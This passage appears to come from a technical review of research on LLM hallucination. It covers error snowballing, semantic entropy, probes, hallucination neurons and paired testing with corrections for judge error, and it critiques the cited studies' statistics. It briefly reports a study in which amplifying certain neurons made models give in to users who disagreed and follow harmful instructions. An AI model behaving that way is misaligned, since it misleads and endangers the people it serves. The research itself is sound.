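The relative risk rises with model size, but the difference between the two rates stays at 20–21 points in the three larger models. The relative risk rises because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. Their runs of false claims also seem to be shorter. In another part of the study, about 6.0 more false claims followed the first one in a run in the smallest model, compared with 2.2 in Qwen3-8B.

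As with runs of wrong answers in a conversation, the clusters could simply reflect harder topics. Suppose that 20% of the claims are false in half of the answers and 60% in the other half, and that no claim affects any other. The rates after a false claim and after a true one are then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6}{0.2 + 0.6} = 0.50, \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.33$$

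The relative risk is 1.5, about the same as in the table, although the claims in each answer are independent. Leaving out answers whose claims are all true or all false doesn't solve this problem, because nearly every long answer in the example contains both true and false claims.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti explains the clusters by comparing each model with a stronger one, usually the largest in the same family. If the smaller model gives a possible next token $x$ the probability $p_M(x)$ and the stronger one gives it $p_O(x)$, the gap between them is

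$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

A positive gap means that the smaller model overrates the token. Averaged over the tokens that the smaller model might pick, the squared gap splits into two parts:

$$E[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(E[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

Bias is the average disagreement, and risk is how much the disagreement varies from token to token. Suppose the smaller model gives two birth years a probability of 0.5 each and the stronger model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The gaps in log probability are −0.47 and 0.92, with an average of 0.22. Bias squared is then about 0.05 and risk about 0.48, so the disagreement depends mostly on which year the smaller model picks. That year then stays in the text and affects everything that follows. Chakrabarti calls this turning risk into bias.

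Bias and risk both shrank from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-14B, so the larger models disagreed less with the stronger model. Bias shrank faster, which raised risk's share of the squared gap from 31% to 49%.

In Chakrabarti's account, the risk persists after a false claim while the model's own uncertainty, measured as entropy, soon fades. Both jump when the false claim begins. Entropy then falls halfway back in less than one token, while risk takes 3.4–4.6 tokens. But the Qwen models made only about one claim every 30 tokens, so most of the extra risk would be gone before the next claim. In the fitted curves, risk (measured as a standard deviation) settles 0–9% above its level before the error, and entropy settles 11–45% above. The lasting rise is larger for entropy than for risk, which is nearly the opposite of what the account describes.

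To test whether risk causes later false claims, Chakrabarti ran both models together. Wherever the smaller model greatly underrated the stronger model's preferred token, he briefly replaced its probabilities with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap. The squared term makes tokens with unusually large or small gaps less likely, with $\lambda$ setting how much. The last term keeps the average gap at $\mu$, so that only the spread changes. The table shows the share of false claims in the rest of the answer.

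| Model | Unchanged | With reduced risk | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

The answers stayed about as long and contained nearly as many claims, so the models didn't improve by saying less. Increasing the spread instead of reducing it gave little or no benefit in the Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that the direction of the change matters.

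The size of the effect is uncertain because the Qwen and OLMo results come from only about 20 answers per model, and Chakrabarti tried several timings and strengths, then reported the best one for each model. The method also needs a stronger model running at the same time, so he calls the result a ceiling on what a practical method could achieve.

It's also unclear whether the intervention broke a chain of errors. It was active on 16–48 of the roughly 256 tokens in each answer, wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Lowering the probability of tokens that are unlikely under the stronger model could prevent each false claim separately, even if none caused another.

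Chakrabarti therefore ran a second test, reducing the risk only between one false claim and the next, and reports that this prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. But he had chosen cases in which the second claim was false, so almost any change to the text could have made some of them true. After the intervention, 61–67% of Qwen3-8B's second claims were still false, compared with only 50% of the claims that followed a false one in the earlier comparison. The chosen prompts may have been harder than average, but without a control that changes the text in some other way, the test can't show that reducing the risk is what prevented the false claims.

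### Three explanations for late errors

False claims may become more common late in an answer because earlier errors lead to new ones, because the model uses the facts it knows best first, or because the text grows longer and the prompt is further away. All three would produce the same rise in false claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests each explanation separately, using GPT-4o and biographies of 183 people.

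The first experiment confirmed that longer answers are less accurate. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. If the longer biographies repeated the material in the short ones and added about 400 words, about 10.5% of the claims in the added text were unsupported, compared with 5.5% in the short ones.

One experiment tested the effect of earlier errors by changing a fact in the first sentence of a biography, such as moving Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and letting the model continue. The change lowered the accuracy of the first sentence by 14 points, but the rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% without the change. Consecutive errors had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors further apart had essentially none.

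That correlation is easier to reconcile with Chakrabarti's results than it looks. In a series of true and false claims, it roughly equals the error rate after a false claim minus the error rate after a true one. Chakrabarti's figure for that difference was 0.20–0.21 in the larger Qwen models, but it includes the effect of some topics being harder than others. Zhao and colleagues removed most of that effect by comparing each claim with the average for its own answer.

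In a test of whether the length of the preceding text affects accuracy, GPT-4o wrote about one part of a person's life and then wrote 200 words about the person's career. Only the career section was checked. Its accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% whether the first part had about 100 words or more than 400.

Finally, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. The total length was the same, but the model needed more facts about each topic when it covered only one. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. They conclude that late errors occur mainly because the model runs out of reliable facts.

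This is the best evidence on ordinary factual answers, but it doesn't directly show that the model didn't know the facts it got wrong. Asking the model about each claim late in an answer in a new chat, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help to distinguish errors it made because it didn't know the facts from errors it made despite knowing them.

Changing the birthday is also a weak test of snowballing, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date. A model can still describe Ford's films accurately after a wrong birthday, but any explanation of why 9677 is not prime must contain a false claim, because the number is prime. Planting a false profession would be a stronger test.

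Studies of image descriptions also support the idea that models run out of facts. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), objects that weren't in the picture tended to appear late in three older models' descriptions. These invented objects appeared earlier when the prompt already described some of the real objects and asked for other details. They also appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the picture to about a third of its area, which left fewer real objects to describe. Length alone doesn't explain why they appeared earlier.

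The researchers also gave each model five differently worded prompts for the same picture. About 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one of the five replies. If each invention had resulted from a chance error earlier in the reply, the replies would probably have shared fewer inventions.

### When earlier errors do matter

Earlier errors have a clearer effect in tasks that give the model all the facts it needs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each step by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so starting from a wrong total didn't count as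 a new error.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history. The effect of length almost disappeared in very large models, but they still did worse after errors.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, also edited earlier text, in tasks such as multiplying matrices, where every part of a long answer has exactly one right value. They too found that both earlier errors and length affected accuracy, though the effect of length was limited. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer mattered more than whether the most recent items were correct. Results for calculations may not carry over to facts, but if this one holds for biographies, a single planted error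 among some 60 claims would have little effect, which is what Zhao and colleagues found. Changing a third or half of the claims would test this.

Summaries are an intermediate case because the prompt contains the facts, but the model still has to keep to them over a long answer. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each one. For documents of about 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral-7B showed little or no drop for most document lengths. Scores for human summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so support doesn't inevitably decline toward the end of a summary.

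By the end of a summary, Llama's attention had shifted towards the text it had already written, while Mistral's had changed little. This fits the idea that a model relies less on its source as it writes, but evidence from two models isn't enough to establish it, and attention may shift for other reasons. Summarizing the document in pieces and merging the results reduced the gap between the last fifth of Llama's summaries and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. This also fits the idea, although the merged summary may have arranged the material differently.

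Errors can also carry over between replies. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common in later turns of conversations about law, medicine and research, where models had to cite sources, but less common in conversations about code. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first replies appeared again later. Another model wrote the follow-up questions after reading the conversation, so the increase may also be partly due to later questions asking for more obscure details.

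Reasoning can protect a model from its earlier errors. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their history. Their reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers, which may be why errors in those answers didn't lower accuracy.

A model that works from an earlier attempt may not have the same protection. Cheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in experiments with wrong drafts. They also had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B revise its own solutions over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, while taking a majority vote among separate attempts raised it. Recognizing an error may also not be enough for a model to recover from it. According to *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large models were nearly perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts, but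 often failed to recover when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning.

### Weaker warning signs after onset

A chain of false claims may be easiest to detect at its start. Chakrabarti scored false claims by semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, false claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28–34% lower on average than the first false claim. The average fell from 0.365 to 0.264 in the smallest model and from 0.255 to 0.167 in Qwen3-8B. A detector with a fixed entropy threshold would therefore miss more of the later false claims.

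He argues that such detectors are blind to risk because they use only the model's own probabilities. That goes too far, since part of the risk does depend on those probabilities alone:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta] = \mathrm{Var}[\log p_M] + \mathrm{Var}[\log p_O] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\log p_M, \log p_O]$$

The first term doesn't require a stronger model. A detector can also be useful without computing the risk exactly, as long as it tends to score false claims higher than true ones.

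The comparison covers only false claims, so it can't show how well the detector works. If semantic entropy falls just as much for true claims later in an answer, a lower threshold there would restore most of the detector's accuracy. The method may also contribute to the fall. It compares each claim with 25 new answers to the same prompt, and the score is low when all 25 have the same relation to the claim, even if none mentions it. An obscure fabricated claim late in an answer could therefore score low because the other answers don't discuss it.

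A similar drop occurs within a single false phrase. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used replies from four Llama-2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from supported text with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the passage the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, little better than guessing. The signal for the first token also varied a lot between replies.

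This would be expected if the first token largely determines the rest of the phrase. When a model invents a surname, its probability may be spread over many possible first tokens, but once it has written one, the rest of the name is easy to predict. Averaging entropy over a whole false phrase can therefore hide the one high-entropy token that could have served as a warning.

Wrong answers earlier in a conversation can have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* found that models became more confident after seeing answers in the conversation, even wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, more than 75% of the wrong answers they then chose repeated an earlier wrong answer. Some of this repetition would happen by chance, because the questions were multiple-choice and had few wrong options.

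Amit and colleagues found that, across more than 50 models, reasoning raised accuracy but made confidence scores worse at ranking correct parts of an answer above incorrect ones, so the remaining errors may be no easier to find. They also found that the scores distinguished right from wrong better for whole lines than for the individual items in them. A user may therefore be able to tell which line of a long answer needs checking, but not which name or number in it is wrong.

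## How to test whether a condition causes fabrication

Confidence scores may help a user find a false claim, but they don't show what led the model to make it. To find that out, researchers have to change one feature of the prompt, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model fabricates more often. Suppose they suspect that asking for an exact date makes a model invent details. A test would have seven steps:

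1. Name one condition. "Precise prompts" is too broad, because it covers narrow topics and long questions as well as requests for dates. "The prompt asks for an exact date" is narrow enough to test.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in that condition. Both might ask for a short account of the founding of the same museum, and one would add "Give the exact date."
3. Check beforehand what the model knows, by asking for each fact several times in a neutral form. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, asked each question ten times and kept only those that the model got right every time or never.
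4. Sample several answers to each prompt, because a single answer may be luck.
5. Split the answers into claims.
6. Verify each claim against outside sources, without letting the checker see which prompt produced it.
7. Count abstentions separately from correct and fabricated answers.

The advance check shows whether the request affects the model's answers about facts it knows, facts it doesn't know, or both. But the answers from that check can't also serve as the control condition, because if a model got a fact right ten times out of ten, new answers can only match that score or fall below it. Both prompts in a pair therefore need new answers.

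Checking claims is the slowest part. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes two existing tools, FActScore and SAFE, which extract the claims from an answer, search for evidence on each one, and compare the two. A single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. Obeso and colleagues instead check only entities, such as names, dates and citations, where they appear in the original text. This takes less work and shows where each error occurs, but it can miss a false link between two real entities.

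### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers write a pair of prompts about each of 400 historical events, and one prompt in each pair asks for the exact date. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model answers each prompt once, and an answer counts as a fabrication if it contains any invented detail.

| | Fabrication without the request | No fabrication without the request | Total |
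|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication with the request | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| No fabrication with the request | 24 | 256 | 280 |
| Total | 84 | 316 | 400 |

The model fabricates on 30% of the items with the request and 21% without it, a difference of 9 percentage points. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs, uses only the items on which the two outcomes differ. There are 84 of these, and if the request had no effect, they should split about evenly. Instead, 60 items fail only with the request and 24 only without it, so the test statistic is

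$$\frac{(60-24)^2}{60+24} \approx 15.4$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.6 to 13.4 points. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 400 events, the corresponding statistic would be only about 8.5, and the difference could have arisen because one set was harder.

The 24 items that fail only without the request don't show that the request helped on those particular items. A model that samples its answers would produce some mismatches even if it got the same prompt twice, but about as many items would fail only on the first run as only on the second.

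With five answers per prompt, the researchers would calculate the share of fabricated answers for each prompt, subtract one share from the other within each pair, and analyze the 400 differences. Treating the 2,000 answers on each side as independent would overstate the evidence.

The 9 points also don't show how much of a date the model invented. The model might have the year right and invent only the day or month, as in Ellinger and Groh's study of birth and death dates, so the researchers should also compare the years alone.

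Abstentions can also change the interpretation. Suppose the model abstained on 20 events with the request and 80 without it. It would have fabricated in 120 of 380 answers (32%) with the request and 84 of 320 (26%) without it. The difference per answer is only about 5 percentage points. Much of the effect would therefore come from the model abstaining less.

### Errors by the judge

Researchers often use another language model to judge which answers contain fabrications. The judge's sensitivity is the share of answers with fabrications that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it doesn't flag. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity misses 10% of the answers with fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

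Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct accuracy scores for such errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction for a failure rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the example, the rate with the request becomes $(0.30-0.05)/0.85 \approx 29.4\%$ and the rate without it $(0.21-0.05)/0.85 \approx 18.8\%$. The difference grows from 9 to about 10.6 percentage points.

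This assumes that the judge is equally reliable with and without the request, but an exact date may be harder to confirm than a year. If the judge raised false alarms on 16% of the answers with exact dates, the corrected rate with the request would be 18.9%, and the effect would disappear. Such an error rate is realistic, because Obeso and colleagues found a similar one when they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their judge, a Claude model with web search, caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities that were still correct.

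Applying the same correction for judge error to both sides of a comparison can make a wrong result worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that to 33.0. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Measuring its errors separately for each model moved the estimate to −0.2 points, but the uncertainty range ran from −63.5 to +52.8.

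The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from each side, but this adds uncertainty. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the corrected difference in the date example would be 10.6 points, give or take 5.2. Estimating those rates from 50 fabrications and 150 other answers on each side would widen the margin to about 7.6 points, using the variance formula from Lee and colleagues. Fiedler also advises keeping pairs together when resampling to estimate uncertainty, so that each resample includes both answers about an event or neither.

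A judge that sees only the text may also accept claims because they look plausible. "14 May 1871" looks more like a researched fact than "around 1870", so the judge could miss more fabrications among exact dates and hide a real effect.

### Other common mistakes

If the two sets of prompts concern different events, the comparison may only show which events are harder. Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this because it can account only for recorded features, even in a regression as large as the one by Watson and colleagues on 369,837 questions.

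Some hallucination studies count every wrong answer as an invention, including errors the model has learned, such as a popular but mistaken date for a battle. Repeated sampling can help separate the two, because a learned error tends to stay the same across samples while an invented date often varies.

A result from one model and one wording may not apply to others. "Give the exact date" and "On what day did this happen?" are the same request, but one wording might lead to longer answers. Testing several wordings on several models would show whether the effect comes from the request itself.

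### Dividing the blame between prompt and model

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to measure how far hallucinations come from the prompt and how far from the model. They tested five open models with five styles of prompt: a plain question, a question with worked examples, one with an instruction to be accurate, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and one that was vague or misleading. If $H_i$ is a model's hallucination rate under style $i$ and $\bar{H}$ is its average over all $n$ styles, its prompt sensitivity is

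$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|H_i - \bar{H}\right|$$

For example, a model with a rate of 20% under four styles and 40% under the fifth averages 24% and has a prompt sensitivity of $(4+4+4+4+16)/5 = 6.4$ points, or 0.064. Model variability is the same calculation for one prompt across several models.

| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
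| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

Prompt sensitivity is a reasonable summary of how much a model's rate varies, but the labels are unreliable. The cutoff between high and low is the median of these five models, so adding a sixth could change a model's label without any change in its behavior. Mistral falls below both medians, so it should be "unclassified" by the paper's own rule. Model variability is defined as how models differ on a prompt, so it's unclear how each model can have its own value.

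The prompts also differ in more than style. Hallucination rates averaged 38.3% for vague prompts and 18.1% for step-by-step ones. But the example of a vague prompt falsely suggests that the Swiss capital is Geneva, and the example of a step-by-step prompt includes the correct answer, Bern. The comparison therefore can't show that vagueness or reasoning caused the difference.

The reported data are inconsistent as well. One table gives LLaMA 2 a rate of 27.8% on TruthfulQA and another gives 31.2%. The paper also lists hallucination rates for GPT-4 but names GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate.

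Even perfect data might not show what share of fabrications each condition causes. Suppose a model invents a date only when it doesn't know the real one and the prompt asks for it. Either teaching the model the date or removing the request would prevent all of these fabrications, so each condition would account for 100% of them. It makes more sense to measure how much a particular change to the prompt alters a particular model's fabrication rate, which a paired test can do.

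### Semantic entropy

Other methods look for signs of fabrication in the model's output or hidden states. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers and had a language model group them, putting two answers together if each implied the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

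$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times for a person's birthday and answers 3 July six times, 15 June three times and 1 January once. The semantic entropy is $0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 \approx 1.3$ bits. If all ten answers were 3 July, each worded differently, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over the exact wordings would be 3.3 bits.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.687. Semantic entropy needs no training. The classifier does, and it did worse on question types that were not in its training data.

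The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The scores count all wrong answers, so they may understate how well the method detects confabulations. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. For example, if a model gives the same invented date ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero.

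The method can also raise false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and predicted a confabulation. In the date experiment, this could increase semantic entropy for the prompts without the request even if the model invented nothing, because the model is free to give either form.

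### Probes for invented names and dates

Semantic entropy requires several answers to each question, but a probe can read a model's hidden states while the model writes a single answer. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to estimate, for each token, the probability that it belongs to an invented entity. They prompted models for long answers with many specific details, and a Claude model with web search labelled the names, dates and citations. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, since a phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits.

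The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each percentage is the share of invented entities that a method caught when it falsely flagged 10% of the other entities, with the AUROC in parentheses. For the mathematics test, the figures measure detection of wrong answers instead of invented entities. The last column is for a probe trained together with small additions to the model.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with additions |
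|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% (0.71) | 65% (0.87) | 72% (0.90) |
| Long medical answers | 26% (0.60) | 65% (0.87) | 71% (0.91) |
| Trivia questions | 55% (0.81) | 86% (0.95) | 95% (0.98) |
| Mathematics problems | 40% (0.79) | 69% (0.86) | 65% (0.88) |

The probes did well even on the medical and mathematics test sets, which the researchers had kept out of training, so the probes seem to detect something fairly general. Small neural networks may work better than linear probes, since *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with them.

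A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for everyday use. If 20 of 100 entities in an answer are invented, the best probe would flag about 14 of them and 8 correct ones. If 5 are invented, it would flag about 4 of them and 9 or 10 correct ones. The scoring labels also contain errors, because they come from the same judge that wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct entities in the planted-error test.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop an answer and replace it with an abstention whenever a token's score was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

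Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02–0.04 of the result on the original model's text. A model reading another model's text can't detect how uncertain the writer was, so the probe may partly detect whether the reading model recognizes an entity. That would help find errors but wouldn't explain why the writing model made them.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

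Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons. They measured how much each neuron contributed while six models answered trivia questions. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed its weights on most neurons to zero. It kept less than 0.1% of the neurons.

Accuracy in identifying hallucinated trivia answers was 70–84% with these neurons and 56–68% with the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy with the selected neurons ranged from 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Random neurons reached 80.9% on these questions in one model, so high accuracy was not always specific to the selected neurons.

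Later studies disagree about how well such detectors transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six kinds of task and found that detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on but only 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

The format of the tasks could also explain this. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the model had misjudged the tone of financial news or missed a flaw in code. If most of a model's errors on one task are a wrong "yes", neurons that help produce "yes" will predict errors there, but might predict correct answers on another task. That would fit the AUROC of 0.210, far below chance, that they got when they applied one model's code detector to moral questions. Detectors transferred best between law and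 science, which were both multiple-choice tests.

Cavus and colleagues found that detectors transferred better between three sets of factual questions in the same open format, with AUROCs of 0.626–0.868. But a detector can rank answers well and still have the wrong cutoff for a new task. A detector trained on ordinary search questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical ones, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hallucinated and correct answers) was 54%, barely better than guessing.

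### From a signal to a cause

A good detector shows that fabrication is likely at a particular point in the text. It can help researchers find the onset of fabrication or decide which claims to check first, although detection signals often weaken after the onset. But a detector can't show that a condition caused the fabrication. If a probe's scores rise when a prompt asks for an exact date, the model may be fabricating more, or the probe may be responding to dates.

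*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) selects features that favor the wrong answer over the right one, trains a classifier on them, and calls this "causal hallucination detection". But none of the method's three stages switches a feature off to see whether the answer changes, so the method doesn't test whether those features cause the wrong answer.

The studies of neurons intervened by changing the neurons' activity, with mixed results. When Gao and colleagues increased the activity of the selected neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user who disagreed and follow harmful instructions. This is evidence that the neurons affect compliance, which can lead to fabrication but isn't the same thing. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off selected neurons in three models, the error rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316).

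Cavus and colleagues report a significant causal effect, but it is the opposite of the expected one. Switching off neurons that promote hallucination should make answers more accurate, yet accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% in one model and from 48.6% to 47.7% in another. In the second model, intervening on random neurons instead raised accuracy to 50.4%, a larger change than switching off the chosen neurons produced. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the models may have refused more often without fabricating more.

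The statistics for the second model are also doubtful. With 500 questions, a drop of 0.9 points is a net change of four or five answers, which is too few to give the reported p-value of 0.026. The test probably treated five runs as if each had used new questions.

Even a successful intervention, such as activation patching at the start of an answer, shows only that changing the model in that way changes the output. To connect a neuron to a trigger, researchers would have to vary both. In the date example, they could rerun all 400 pairs with the selected neurons switched off, then again with random neurons off instead. If the gap between 120 and 84 fabrications closed only when the selected neurons were off, and the model didn't just abstain more, this would be good evidence that asking for a date acts through those neurons. If both numbers fell by the same amount, the neurons would contribute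 to fabrication in general but wouldn't explain the effect of asking for a date.
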